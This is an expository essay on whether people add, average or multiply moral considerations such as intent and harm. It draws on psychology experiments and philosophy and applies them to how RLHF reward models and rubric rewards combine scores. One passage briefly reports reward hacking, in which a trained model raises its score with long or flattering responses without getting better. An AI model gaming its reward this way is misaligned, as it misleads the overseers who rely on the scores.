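# Do people combine moral considerations by adding them, and what follows for reward models

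## What it means to combine moral considerations, and what a reward model is

When people judge how much blame somebody deserves, they usually consider several facts. Suppose a man in an office tips a cup of coffee over a colleague's desk. The colleague will want to know whether he meant to do it, and will also look at the damage, which might be a page of smudged notes or a dead laptop. Each of these facts is a consideration, meaning a piece of morally relevant information about the case. The colleague arrives at a single degree of blame, and so must somehow have combined the two considerations. Since the 1960s psychologists have run experiments to find out how people do this, and philosophers have argued over whether moral factors could simply add up. The question now has practical importance too, because developers train many AI systems with a reward model, a function that gives each output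 one score to reflect how people would evaluate it, and such functions often work by adding.

Blame depends on more than intention and the degree of harm. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological research, also lists the agent's causal part in the harm, the agent's reasons if the act was intentional, and whether the agent could and should have prevented the outcome if it was not. People usually decide first whether the act was intentional, and that judgment determines whether they then consider reasons or preventability.

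The type of moral judgment also matters. Malle distinguishes judgments of blame from judgments of badness, permissibility, and moral wrongness. In experiments that compared these, the outcome affected judgments of blame more than judgments of wrongness or permissibility. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, similarly conclude that outcomes change how people seek and weigh information about the agent's mental states, especially when judging blame and punishment, while wrongness depends largely on the mental states themselves. Intent also adds less to praise for a good act than to blame for a bad one. A rule that describes blame well might therefore fail to describe wrongness or praise.

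Some moral judgments hardly come in degrees. In a large corpus of American English, Malle found that "bad" appears 216 times as often in graded phrases (such as "how bad") as in categorical ones, while the ratio for "permissible" and similar words was between 0.2 and 1.5. The rules below all produce a number, which suits a graded judgment such as blame, but a judgment such as "forbidden" also requires a cut-off.

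### Valuing and combining

To arrive at a degree of blame, the colleague has to give each consideration a value and then combine the values.

The scale value of a consideration is how good or bad the person takes it to be. Someone who backs up every file might rate the dead laptop 3 on a scale of badness, while someone else would rate it 9. Weight is how much the consideration counts in the overall judgment. A person can agree that the loss was terrible and still hold that damage matters little compared with motive. Intention can also take values other than "accident" and "deliberate". In research that Malle reports, blame rose linearly from agents who only thought about breaking a norm, to those who wanted to, to those who intended to.

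Two people who disagree about the man with the coffee may differ in the values they give each consideration or in how they combine those values, and a single rating is not enough to tell which. A colleague who reports blame of 6 could have given the accident 0 and the laptop 6 and added them, or given the accident 1, for carelessness, and multiplied it by 6 for the laptop.

The psychologist Norman Anderson claims in *Information Integration Theory* that three simple rules for combining information (adding, averaging and multiplying) appear in experiments across most of psychology, including moral judgment. In his view, the rules hold across ages and cultures, while the values people put into them are personal. So people could reach very different moral verdicts by the same rule.

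Write $s_1$ for the scale value of the intention, $s_2$ for that of the harm, $w_1$ and $w_2$ for their weights, and $J$ for the overall judgment. The additive rule is

$$J = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2.$$

Each consideration makes its own contribution, and neither contribution depends on the other. The averaging rule divides the same sum by the total weight:

$$J = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2}{w_1 + w_2}.$$

This is a weighted mean, so the result can never lie outside the range of the values that go in. If the colleague already knows that the act was deliberate (8) and then learns that the harm was slight (2), adding takes the judgment up to 10, while averaging with equal weights takes it down to 5. In the same way, a mildly good fact can lower a very good impression. The multiplicative rule is

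$$J = s_1 \times s_2.$$

Here one consideration scales the effect of the other, and a value of zero removes that effect. The formula has no separate weights because they would only multiply every judgment by the same constant.

Suppose an accident scores 0 and a deliberate act 8, while the smudged notes score 2 and the dead laptop 6. Higher numbers mean more blame, and the two considerations have equal weight (each weight is 1 in the additive rule).

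| Rule | Intention | Small harm (2) | Large harm (6) | Effect of the larger harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Accident (0) | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Adding | Deliberate (8) | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Averaging | Accident (0) | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Averaging | Deliberate (8) | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Multiplying | Accident (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplying | Deliberate (8) | 16 | 48 | +32 |

Under adding, the dead laptop counts 4 points more against the man than the smudged notes do, whether or not he meant to spill the coffee. Under averaging, the difference is 2 points, also regardless of intent. Under multiplying, the difference is zero if the spill was an accident and 32 points if it was deliberate.

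This difference is something an experimenter can look for without knowing anybody's scale values in advance. The method is a factorial design: an experiment that presents every combination of the levels of two or more considerations. Here that means four stories, with a rating of blame for each. The experimenter takes the effect of the larger harm when the act is deliberate and subtracts the effect of the larger harm when it is an accident:

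$$(J_{\text{deliberate, large}} - J_{\text{deliberate, small}}) - (J_{\text{accident, large}} - J_{\text{accident, small}}).$$

If people add, intention cancels inside each bracket and the result is zero, whatever values they hold. The result is also zero if they average with weights that stay the same from story to story. If they multiply, the result is the gap between the two intentions times the gap between the two harms, which here is $8 \times 4 = 32$. On a graph with harm on the horizontal axis and a line for each intention, a result of zero appears as two parallel lines.

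A result other than zero is an interaction, which means the effect of one consideration changes with the level of another. Multiplication is only one way to produce an interaction. In a crossover, a consideration raises the judgment in one setting and lowers it in another. For example, a more expensive present to a friend looks more generous, but a more expensive present from a builder to the official about to judge his bid looks worse.

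The sizes of the differences matter here because the order of the four judgments reveals very little about whether people add or multiply. Malle reports that people in several such experiments ranked the cases consistently. They gave the least blame when neither intention nor outcome was bad, more for an accident, still more for a failed attempt, and the most for an intentional violation. The additive numbers in the table follow that order (2, 6, 10, 14), but so do the multiplicative ones if an accident is worth 1 instead of 0 (2, 6, 16, 48). To tell the two rules apart, researchers have to assume that a four-point step means the same at the bottom of the rating scale as at the top, and a suitable rescaling of the ratings can make some interactions disappear. Researchers also can't use this kind of factorial design to distinguish adding from averaging unless they vary how many considerations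 people receive.

### What a reward model is

Most discussion of reward models concerns language models, programs that produce a written response to a prompt. A user might ask one how to tell a colleague about a ruined laptop. One response rather brusquely recommends owning up at once, while another is warm but suggests blaming the cleaner. People can say which they prefer, but nobody can write a formula for a good response in advance or employ enough people to judge every response produced in training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and fit a function, the reward model, that predicts them.

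The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into four stages. Developers first train a language model on examples. They then collect preferences between pairs of responses to the same prompt, from human labelers or from another scoring model. Next they fit the reward model to these preferences, and finally they use the reward model to train the language model further.

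The third stage needs some link between scores and choices, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Developers fit the model by making the choices people made as probable as possible, which they do by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice. A lead of 2 points for the response the person preferred gives a loss of about 0.13, and the same lead for the rejected response gives a loss of about 2.13.

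*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says the formula assumes that preferences depend only on differences in score and that they are transitive (whoever prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ will probably prefer $A$ to $C$). Real preferences violate both assumptions. Neither assumption restricts how the considerations within one response combine into its score. A developer could compute $r_A$ by adding a value for honesty to a value for kindness, or by multiplying the two, and could use either result in the formula, because the formula only subtracts one response's score from another's.

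In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model combines considerations differently from the people whose choices it is supposed to predict, the language model learns from the reward model's way of combining them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure called reward hacking, in which the score goes up but the behavior does not improve, for instance because the reward model has learned to give higher scores to long or flattering responses. In a variant called direct preference optimization, developers fit the language model to the comparisons without building a separate reward model, and the reward is implicit in the language model.

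### Three things called "linear"

People who call a reward model linear may have quite different objects in mind, and whether the model adds moral considerations depends on which.

The oldest sense is a weighted sum of named features, where a feature is a measured property of an option or an output. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give the example of a car journey, with features such as the duration of the trip in seconds, its cost in dollars and the peak acceleration. The reward is

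$$R = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n,$$

where each $x$ is a feature and each $w$ its weight. Shi and Knox find the weights by asking people to choose between invented trips. Suppose somebody accepts paying 3 dollars more to arrive ten minutes sooner. Then a minute is worth at least 30 cents to that person. If the same person refuses to pay 6 dollars more for the ten minutes, a minute is worth at most 60 cents, and further questions can narrow the range as far as anyone likes. The procedure is efficient because it takes additivity for granted. Each answer carries over to every other trip only if a minute has the same price on a smooth ride as on a frightening one.

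Shi and Knox defend the linear form partly on computational grounds and partly with an argument that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made in 2000, that designers can put any nonlinearity into the features. In the coffee case, a designer could add a third feature, the product of intention and harm. The reward would still be a weighted sum of its features, but the effect of harm would depend on intention. A linear reward over named features therefore commits its designer to the additive rule for moral considerations when each consideration is its own feature and no feature combines several of them.

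Rubrics give the second sense. A rubric is a list of written criteria, and a judge, usually another language model, checks the output against each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of 7 to 20 items to train a model on questions in medicine and science. In the version that they call explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

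$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is the mark on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. They set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

In a rubric with one criterion of each kind, the weights total 2.9. A response that fails the essential criterion but meets the other three gets 1.9 out of 2.9, or about 0.66. A response that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall, but fails the important and optional criteria, gets the same score. This is offsetting, which means making up for something bad by adding something good. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies it as a weakness of the standard rubric reward, because a response can miss a critical criterion and earn the lost reward back on easier ones.

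The formula is a weighted mean, but it behaves like the additive rule rather than the averaging rule. The denominator includes every criterion in the rubric, whether or not the response meets it, so it is constant for a given prompt, and meeting one more criterion can never lower the reward.

Rubric rewards also involve the two steps of valuing and combining. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes summing or averaging as the default, and treats the weights on the criteria and the method of aggregation as separate choices. It also shows that a criterion's influence depends on more than its official weight. Many judges give a continuous score instead of a yes or no, and the gap between the average score for responses that meet a criterion and for those that fail it varies across criteria. A criterion's real influence on the expected reward is its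 weight times this gap. With the judge model Mistral-7B on one dataset, the gaps averaged about 22 points with a standard deviation of about 9, so two criteria of equal weight could easily differ twofold in their contribution. Evening out the gaps lowered the share of response groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the correction magnified the judge's errors on criteria with small gaps.

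The third sense belongs to the standard reward model for language models. As Yang and colleagues explain, developers usually start from a trained language model and use it to turn the prompt and the response into a long list of numbers, $h$. They then attach a final step, the reward head, which is typically a single linear layer:

$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

This too is a weighted sum of features, but the features are whatever the neural network has learned to compute. No one has named them or chosen them to stand for honesty or harm. The mapping from the text to $h$ can be as nonlinear as the network allows. Suppose one of the numbers in $h$ were 0 for both accidental spills, 16 for the deliberate spill on the notes and 48 for the deliberate spill on the laptop. A linear head that put all its weight on that number would reproduce the multiplicative rows of the table exactly.

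So only a sum over named features or over rubric scores directly assumes that named considerations add. In both cases someone has decided what the considerations are, and the formula fixes how each one enters the total. With a linear head on learned features, they may or may not add. The network may have learned to treat intention and harm as separate contributions, or it may have learned that harm counts for less when nobody meant it. A researcher could find out with a factorial design, by giving the reward model the four coffee stories in otherwise identical text and checking whether the dead laptop changes the score by the same amount in the accidental version as in the deliberate one.

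## The view that people add considerations up

Much of the additive view's appeal comes from how deciding feels. A colleague deciding whether to report the man who spilled the coffee may think of the ruined laptop and want to report him, then remember that he apologized and want to let it go. Philosophers compare this to a pair of scales, with the reasons for an act in one pan and the reasons against it in the other. One ought to act if the reasons for it weigh more.

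Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, turns the picture into a formula before criticizing it. Each relevant factor $x_i$ is 1 if it obtains and −1 if it does not. Its weight $w_i$ is positive if the factor counts for the act and negative if it counts against. One ought to act when

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n > 0.$$

Keeling's example is going to the dentist. Suppose a toothache has a weight of 3 and having to pay has a weight of −1. Someone with a toothache who has to pay gets 3 − 1 = 2 and ought to go. Someone with no toothache and a free appointment gets −3 + 1 = −2 and ought to stay at home. The formula requires reasons to be separable, which means that neither the direction nor the weight of one reason depends on the others, so the toothache has a weight of 3 whether or not the person has to pay.

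The philosophers Errol Lord and Barry Maguire, whom Keeling quotes, find additivity attractive because it is intuitive, workable and theoretically simple. It is workable because it needs only twenty weights to cover all 1,048,576 combinations of twenty yes-or-no considerations. Anyone who knows the weights can also state how much each consideration contributed to a verdict. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, list studies that fitted models of this general kind to people's choices about who should receive a kidney, how to distribute food to food banks, and whom a driverless car should spare.

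Additivity also justifies a common method in moral philosophy. To find out whether a factor matters, a philosopher compares two cases that differ only in that factor, then applies the conclusion to other cases. That last step is safe if reasons are separable, though Shelly Kagan has attacked it as a fallacy. Roger Crisp thinks moral theory should aim to find the properties for which the additive assumption holds. John Broome accepts that reasons are weighed against each other but doubts that their weights are as precise as numbers.

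Defenders can answer the obvious counterexamples by changing which considerations are added. The philosopher John Horty imagines deciding whether to go for a run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to run, but together they may be a weaker reason because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose one ought to run when it is both hot and raining, or neither, and not otherwise. If heat alone rules out running, $w_1 - w_2$ must be negative. If rain alone does, $w_2 - w_1$ must be negative too. Both can't be true, so no weights fit. A defender can reply that discomfort is the real reason not to run, and that heat and rain matter only because they affect it. Keeling accepts that this reply is not obviously ad hoc. But it makes the view harder to test, because when an experimenter finds two considerations that don't add, a defender can say they were the wrong ones.

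Keeling's own objection concerns the cut-off. If two factors each have a weight of 1, added when the factor is present and subtracted when it is absent, the sum is 2 with both factors, 0 with one and −2 with neither. If a sum of 0 is enough, either factor alone is enough. If the sum has to exceed 0, both factors are necessary. There are moral cases of each kind, and one cut-off cannot fit them all. Keeling argues that no plausible repair works. But the objection applies to verdicts of "ought" and "ought not", so somebody who claims only that degrees of blame are sums can accept it.

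### Money plus a norm

Economists have written additive formulas for moral choice because money alone fails to explain what people do in experiments. Capraro and Perc (2021) review the evidence in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. When the proposer offers 2 out of 10, the other player is more likely to accept if the proposer's only alternative was to keep all 10 than if it was an even split, even though the offer is the same. In another game, a significant share of people tell the truth even when a lie would make both players richer by the same amount.

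Capraro and Perc therefore suggest that the utility of an action $a$ to a person $i$ is

$$u_i(a) = v_i(\pi_i(a)) + \mu_i P_i(a).$$

Here $\pi_i(a)$ is the money the person gets and $v_i$ is its value to them. $P_i(a)$ is how right the person thinks the action is, and $\mu_i$ is how much they care about doing what they think right. Earlier versions have the same form but a different moral term. Steven Levitt and John List used a general moral cost or benefit, while Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber used how appropriate society considers the action.

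Suppose a woman gets 6 dollars for telling the truth and 10 for lying. She rates the truth +1 and the lie −1, her $\mu$ is 3, and a dollar is worth 1 to her. The truth gives 6 + 3 = 9 and the lie gives 10 − 3 = 7, so she tells the truth. If her $\mu$ were 1, the truth would give 7 and the lie 9, so she would lie. With a $\mu$ of 3, she lies whenever lying pays over 6 dollars more than the truth, whether the truth pays 6 dollars or 60.

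To estimate the weights, researchers ask people to rate how right each action is, then predict choices with a regression on the ratings and payoffs. The coefficient on the ratings gives the average $\mu$. This is good evidence that a moral term belongs in the formula, but researchers assume that it is added to the payoff. A man who values dishonest money at half its face value would, like the woman, tell the truth if offered 6 dollars for the truth or 10 for a lie. If offered 60 or 67, she would lie (64 against 63) but he would not (33.50 against 60). An experimenter would have to vary the stakes to tell them apart. Capraro and Perc call their function a first candidate. The function also leaves open how people arrive at $P$. Harm, fairness and honesty all go into that one rating, and a person might combine them in any way.

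### The Moral Machine and average effects

The largest collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups, each of one to five characters, it should spare. The experiment covered nine attributes. Six described the characters (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status), and each session of 13 dilemmas had two on each of these and one that was entirely random. The other three varied in every dilemma: whether the car had to swerve, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This makes about 26 million possible dilemmas, far too many to study one by one.

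Awad and colleagues summarized the answers with one number per attribute, its effect averaged over all the other attributes. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. For age the effect was 0.49, meaning that people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the younger group than the older one. These dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one, so people spared the younger group about three times in four. The effect for letting the car stay on course was only 0.06, meaning that people chose this roughly 53% of the time.

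A list of nine effects would exist whatever rule people followed, even though it looks like the weights of an additive rule. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced the measure for experiments in which people choose between profiles with randomly drawn attributes. Their example is the income of a political candidate. Voters may react differently to wealth in a conservative and in a liberal, so the measure is the difference that wealth makes to voters' choices, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. Because attributes are assigned at random, rich and poor candidates have on average the same mix of other attributes, and a researcher can simply compare how often voters chose each. Awad and colleagues used linear regression, but with a single yes-or-no attribute a regression just gives the difference between two averages.

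Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the preference for the young is 0.49 both among pedestrians who cross on green and among those who cross on red, so the average is 0.49. Now suppose it is 0.80 on green and 0.18 on red. If half the dilemmas are of each kind, the average is still 0.49, although age matters more than four times as much on green as on red. With three green dilemmas for every red one, the average would be about 0.65, even though nobody's moral views had changed. In a crossover, where the preference reverses between settings, the effects could cancel and leave an average of zero.

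Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, show that in practice a small average effect can hide a real influence. They reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,396 Americans chose between pairs of imaginary immigrants. The original researchers had looked at average effects and found little evidence of a penalty specific to Mexicans. Ham and colleagues tested whether the difference between Mexican and European origin mattered in any way, including in combination with other facts, and found that it did. The average hid this influence partly because ethnocentric respondents reacted differently from others, so the result does not prove that any one person departs from adding.

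Awad and colleagues also calculated effects separately for groups such as passengers and pedestrians, which is a way to look for interactions. Their data are less helpful for finding interactions between the characters' own traits. Age and species varied freely together only in the one random dilemma per session, so most of the 40 million decisions can't be used to test whether those two considerations add.

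### Consistent trade-offs

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested more strictly how people weigh moral values in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They asked 1,745 Americans how a country should end a war that it was certain to win. In one version, 6 million conscripted soldiers would die if the country bombed no civilians, and almost none would die if it killed 4 million civilians. Participants could choose either extreme or a compromise, in which every four civilians killed would save about six soldiers. Each person judged 21 such scenarios with different numbers, then the same 21 again with the story changed so that either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

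Seventy-one percent of participants chose a compromise at least once. Guzmán and colleagues then checked each person's answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a standard of consistency from economics. A person violates it if some answers imply that outcome A is more right than B while others imply, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that B is at least as right as A. Depending on the version of the story, 71% to 78% of people had no violations. People who always pick the same extreme pass automatically, so the results for those who compromised are more informative. Between 58% and 64% of them had no violations, whereas simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 violations.

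Guzmán and colleagues meant the study as a challenge to Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which an emotional alarm forbids killing innocents and cannot be weighed against other values. Greene replied that the theory allows compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that no version of it explains why the compromises were so consistent. Flanigan and Si worry that people forced to choose between, say, their mother and a thousand strangers may answer arbitrarily because they cannot settle the conflict, but most people's answers to the war dilemma were too consistent to be arbitrary.

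Passing the test means that a single function, which assigns each outcome a degree of rightness, could have produced all of a person's answers. It does not mean that the function is a sum. Let $c$ be the millions of civilians spared and $s$ the millions of soldiers saved, and compare three rules:

| Outcome | Sum of lives: $0.61c + 0.39s$ | Sum of square roots: $\sqrt{0.61c} + \sqrt{0.39s}$ | Smaller of $c$ and $s$ |
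|---|---|---|---|
| Spare all civilians ($c=4$, $s=0$) | 2.44 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Compromise ($c=2$, $s=3$) | 2.39 | 2.19 | 2 |
| Save all soldiers ($c=0$, $s=6$) | 2.34 | 1.53 | 0 |

A plain sum of lives is highest at an extreme, except in an exact tie. Each further civilian killed saves the same number of soldiers, so if the first exchange is right, so is the last. The rule therefore cannot describe most of the participants. The sum of square roots is close to the function that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers. It is also additive, but saving another million lives in a group counts for less when more of that group are already safe, so the sum is highest at a compromise. The last rule ranks outcomes by the number of survivors in whichever group has fewer. Under that rule, saving another soldier is worth nothing if fewer civilians than soldiers survive, which clearly violates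 separability. Yet someone who followed it would pass the consistency test and would regularly compromise. Guzmán and colleagues chose a family of functions that are sums by construction, so the good fit does not show that people add, either.

The changes to the story provide some evidence against simple adding. The fitted weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. If willingness were a separate consideration with its own fixed contribution, it would add the same amount to every option in a scenario, so the best option would stay the best. But 78% of people gave different answers when willingness changed. This is an interaction, because willingness altered how much each life counted.

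An additivist can answer as with the heat and the rain, by treating the death of a volunteer and the death of a conscript as different considerations with different weights. This works, but every redescription adds weights, and someone who redescribes freely enough will end up with a separate weight for each of the million combinations and be unable to predict anything.

### The same effect in every company

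The additive view makes a risky prediction only when its holders say in advance what the considerations are. It then implies that each consideration has the same effect whatever other considerations are present. For example, the dead laptop adds the same 4 points of blame whatever else is true of the man and however much else the colleague knows about him.

If people average with fixed weights, the laptop's effect shrinks as they consider more facts, from 2 points with two equally weighted considerations to 1.33 with three. If they multiply, an innocent intention reduces that effect to zero. If some wrongs can't be offset, no apology reduces the blame for them, whereas on the additive view an apology takes as many points off the blame for a murder as off the blame for a coffee stain.

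## The view that people average considerations

In Norman Anderson's information integration theory, people most often combine moral considerations by averaging them, so he expects each fact to lose influence as others are added. Hommers and Anderson note in *Moral Algebra of Harm and Recompense* that researchers had already found the same algebraic rules in judgments of personality, fairness, social attitudes and marriage. If the same rules apply across these areas, moral judgment doesn't need a separate mental process.

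Averaging makes sense for several readings of one quantity. If two thermometers in a room read 20 and 22 degrees, the room is at about 21 degrees. Adding makes sense for quantities that accumulate, such as the cost of two broken laptops. A colleague who treats the man's intention and the damage as two indications of how badly he behaved therefore has a reason to average them, while one who treats each as a further thing he must answer for has a reason to add.

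The full averaging rule also includes the opinion a person holds before hearing anything, called the initial impression, with value $s_0$ and weight $w_0$:

$$J = \frac{w_0 s_0 + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2}{w_0 + w_1 + w_2}.$$

Because the average includes an initial impression, a person who averages can still judge more harshly after learning a second, equally bad fact. Suppose every weight is 1 and the initial impression is 0. One fact worth 6 gives a judgment of 3, two such facts give 4, and ten give about 5.5. The judgment approaches 6 but never exceeds it, whereas adding the ten facts would give 60.

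### Comparing one cue with two

Adding and averaging with fixed weights both give parallel lines, so to tell them apart, an experimenter has to ask for some judgments based on less information. In the coffee case, learning that the harm was slight raised a judgment from 8 to 10 under adding and lowered it from 8 to 5 under averaging.

One such fall would not settle the matter. An additivist could say that a slight harm counts in the man's favor, so that it has a value of −3 and brings 8 down to 5. Experimenters therefore look for a crossover, by adding the same moderate fact to a mild case and to a severe one. Here the moderate fact is a harm worth 4, the weights are equal, and there is no initial impression:

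| What the colleague knows | Adding | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Accident (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Accident (0), moderate harm (4) | 4 | 2 |
| Deliberate (8) | 8 | 8 |
| Deliberate (8), moderate harm (4) | 12 | 6 |

Averaging pulls both judgments toward 4, so the accident looks worse and the deliberate act looks better. If people add instead, the new fact has to move both judgments in the same direction, whatever its value. The test depends only on whether ratings go up or down, so it doesn't require equal steps on the rating scale.

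Parallel lines without such a comparison are consistent with both adding and averaging. For example, Lane and Anderson (1976), whom Hommers and Anderson cite, found parallel lines when people judged gratitude based on somebody's intention and a favorable outcome.

### The ruined stamps

Hommers and Anderson ran the comparison with judgments of punishment. Students in San Diego imagined that another collector had ruined some of their stamps, and marked on a 20-point scale how much punishment he deserved. In some versions he spilled a drink while handling the stamps carefully with tweezers, in others he knocked over an open inkpot after a warning, and in others he poured ink in a fury because the student refused to swap a stamp. He ruined either 2 stamps or a larger number (10 or 16, depending on the experiment), then replaced none, half or all of them.

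In the first three experiments, the lines for culpability and damage were nearly parallel. In the second experiment, ten students also judged cases from a single fact, and the lines crossed. Hearing that the collector had ruined two stamps raised the punishment for an accident and lowered it for a deliberate act. With only ten people, a missing interaction is weak evidence by itself.

Recompense differed in that the more of the stamps the offender had replaced, the less the punishment depended on how many he had ruined and whether he had meant to. On a graph the lines fan out, as they would if recompense multiplied the punishment by some fraction. But averaging also produces a fan if full recompense has a greater weight than no recompense, because a heavier consideration leaves a smaller share for the others. In an invented example, ruining 2 stamps has a value of 6 and ruining 16 has a value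 of 14, both with a weight of 1. If no recompense has a value of 16 and a weight of 1, the two judgments are 11 and 15. If full recompense has a value of 2 and a weight of 3, they are 3 and 5, so the gap falls from 4 points to 2.

To decide between the two explanations, Hommers and Anderson went back to the judgments from a single fact. If people multiplied, all the lines on the graph, including the one for the single fact, would fan out from one common point, but they met at different points. The first experiment gave a similar clue. Telling students about culpability as well as damage and recompense made the lines flatter. Under multiplication, flatter lines should also be lower, but these were higher at five of the six points.

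The averaging rule also lets a researcher separate weight from scale value, which is impossible if people add. A contribution of 6 to a sum could be a value of 6 with a weight of 1 or a value of 2 with a weight of 3, and the ratings would be the same either way. In an average, a consideration with a large weight shrinks the effects of all the others, so a researcher can estimate its weight from the shrinkage. The number of ruined stamps had little effect on punishment, and it also barely shrank the effects of culpability and recompense. Hommers and Anderson conclude that the students thought ruining 16 stamps was much worse than ruining 2 but gave damage little weight in deciding on punishment.

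Recompense had about four times the effect of damage and twice the effect of culpability. Hommers and Anderson call this paradoxical, because the replacements were worth no more than the stamps. This seems to be partly because replacing the stamps reflects well on the person who does it. In the fourth experiment, an insurance company sometimes replaced all the stamps. It made little difference who replaced them after an accident, but after a careless or deliberate act, students punished the offender more if the insurer had replaced them than if he had.

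The order in which students heard the three facts changed the overall level of punishment but not the pattern. Related experiments found the same pattern in German adults and in children as young as four. Some preschoolers judged the offender more leniently for replacing half of a large number of ruined stamps than for replacing half of a small number. Hommers and Anderson explain this with unequal weights, but an additivist could also explain it by counting the stamps replaced instead of the fraction. If replacing a stamp counts more than twice as much in the offender's favor as ruining one counts against him, then ruining sixteen and replacing eight comes out better than ruining two and replacing one.

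### When people fill in the missing cue

Comparing judgments from one cue with judgments from two is unreliable if people guess the missing cue. A student who hears only that the collector poured ink on purpose may assume that he ruined many stamps. The student's judgment would then already reflect both the intent and the assumed damage, so learning that he ruined only two stamps would correct that assumption instead of adding a second cue.

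Hommers and Anderson reply that assumed damage would have the same effect as stated damage, so the line for culpability alone would be parallel to the other lines. Because it crossed them, they infer that such assumptions had little influence.

This reply is right if people assume the same harm whatever the intention. An adder who assumes a harm of 6 in both cases, and adds 8 for malice, gives 6 to the accident and 14 to the deliberate act. On learning that the harm was 4, this person lowers both judgments by 2, and there is no crossover. But people may well expect deliberate acts to do more harm than accidents. An adder who assumes a harm of 2 after an accident and 6 after a deliberate act starts with judgments of 2 and 14. On learning that the harm was 4, this person raises the first judgment to 4 and lowers the second to 12, still only by adding.

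Other evidence makes it less likely that filling in explains everything. Students who heard only that the offender had replaced stamps should have assumed some damage, since otherwise there was nothing to replace. But their ratings did not fit the pattern that an assumed amount of damage would have produced. They seem to have judged the repayment in its own right, perhaps as a sign of good character.

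The psychologist Michael Birnbaum found a similar pattern in a task where people had little reason to guess a missing cue. In Birnbaum (1976), *Intuitive numerical prediction*, people learned to predict a number from each of two cues separately. They then made predictions from one cue or from a pair of independent cues, where neither was a guide to the other. A cue had less effect when it was paired with another, and less still when the other cue was more reliable. Adding predicts neither result, while averaging predicts both if people give more weight to more reliable cues. The task had no moral content, however, so it shows only that people can combine information this way.

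Separate misdeeds would make a cleaner moral test. Nobody who hears that a man poisoned a dog assumes that he also kept a coin he found in a telephone booth. If people thought better of the poisoner after hearing about the coin, filling in would be an unlikely explanation. Adding couldn't explain it either, as long as they thought keeping the coin was at all wrong. The result would also make averaging look rather odd as a moral principle, because a man could improve his standing by committing a second, smaller wrong.

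### Thieves' thoughts and moral character

*Testing the moral algebra of two Kohlbergian informers* (Hommers, Lewand and Ehrmann, 2012) reports a larger test. The researchers borrowed a story from Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that people's moral reasoning develops through a series of stages. In the story, Heinz steals a drug for his sick wife because he cannot afford it. The researchers added a less sympathetic thief, Paul, who steals an expensive watch because he wants it. They asked 181 Germans aged 9 to 27 to act as judges and choose a prison sentence of 0 to 12 months.

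The participants learned how the thief had judged, at the time, his own risk of being caught and punished, the risk to law and order if everyone acted like him, or both. He judged each risk to be low, medium or high. The participants gave longer sentences to a thief who thought the risks were low, and nearly all of them said that a thief morally ought to judge the risks to be high.

The lines crossed in both stories, and this time the crossovers were highly significant. A medium thought about one risk raised the lighter sentences and lowered the heavier ones. It is also harder here to argue that people filled in the missing cue, since a thief may simply not have given the other risk a thought. The effects in months show how much each thought lost when the other joined it:

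| Thief | Thought | Effect alone | Effect beside the other thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | Risk to law and order | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Heinz | Risk to himself | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Paul | Risk to law and order | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Paul | Risk to himself | 1.3 | 0.6 |

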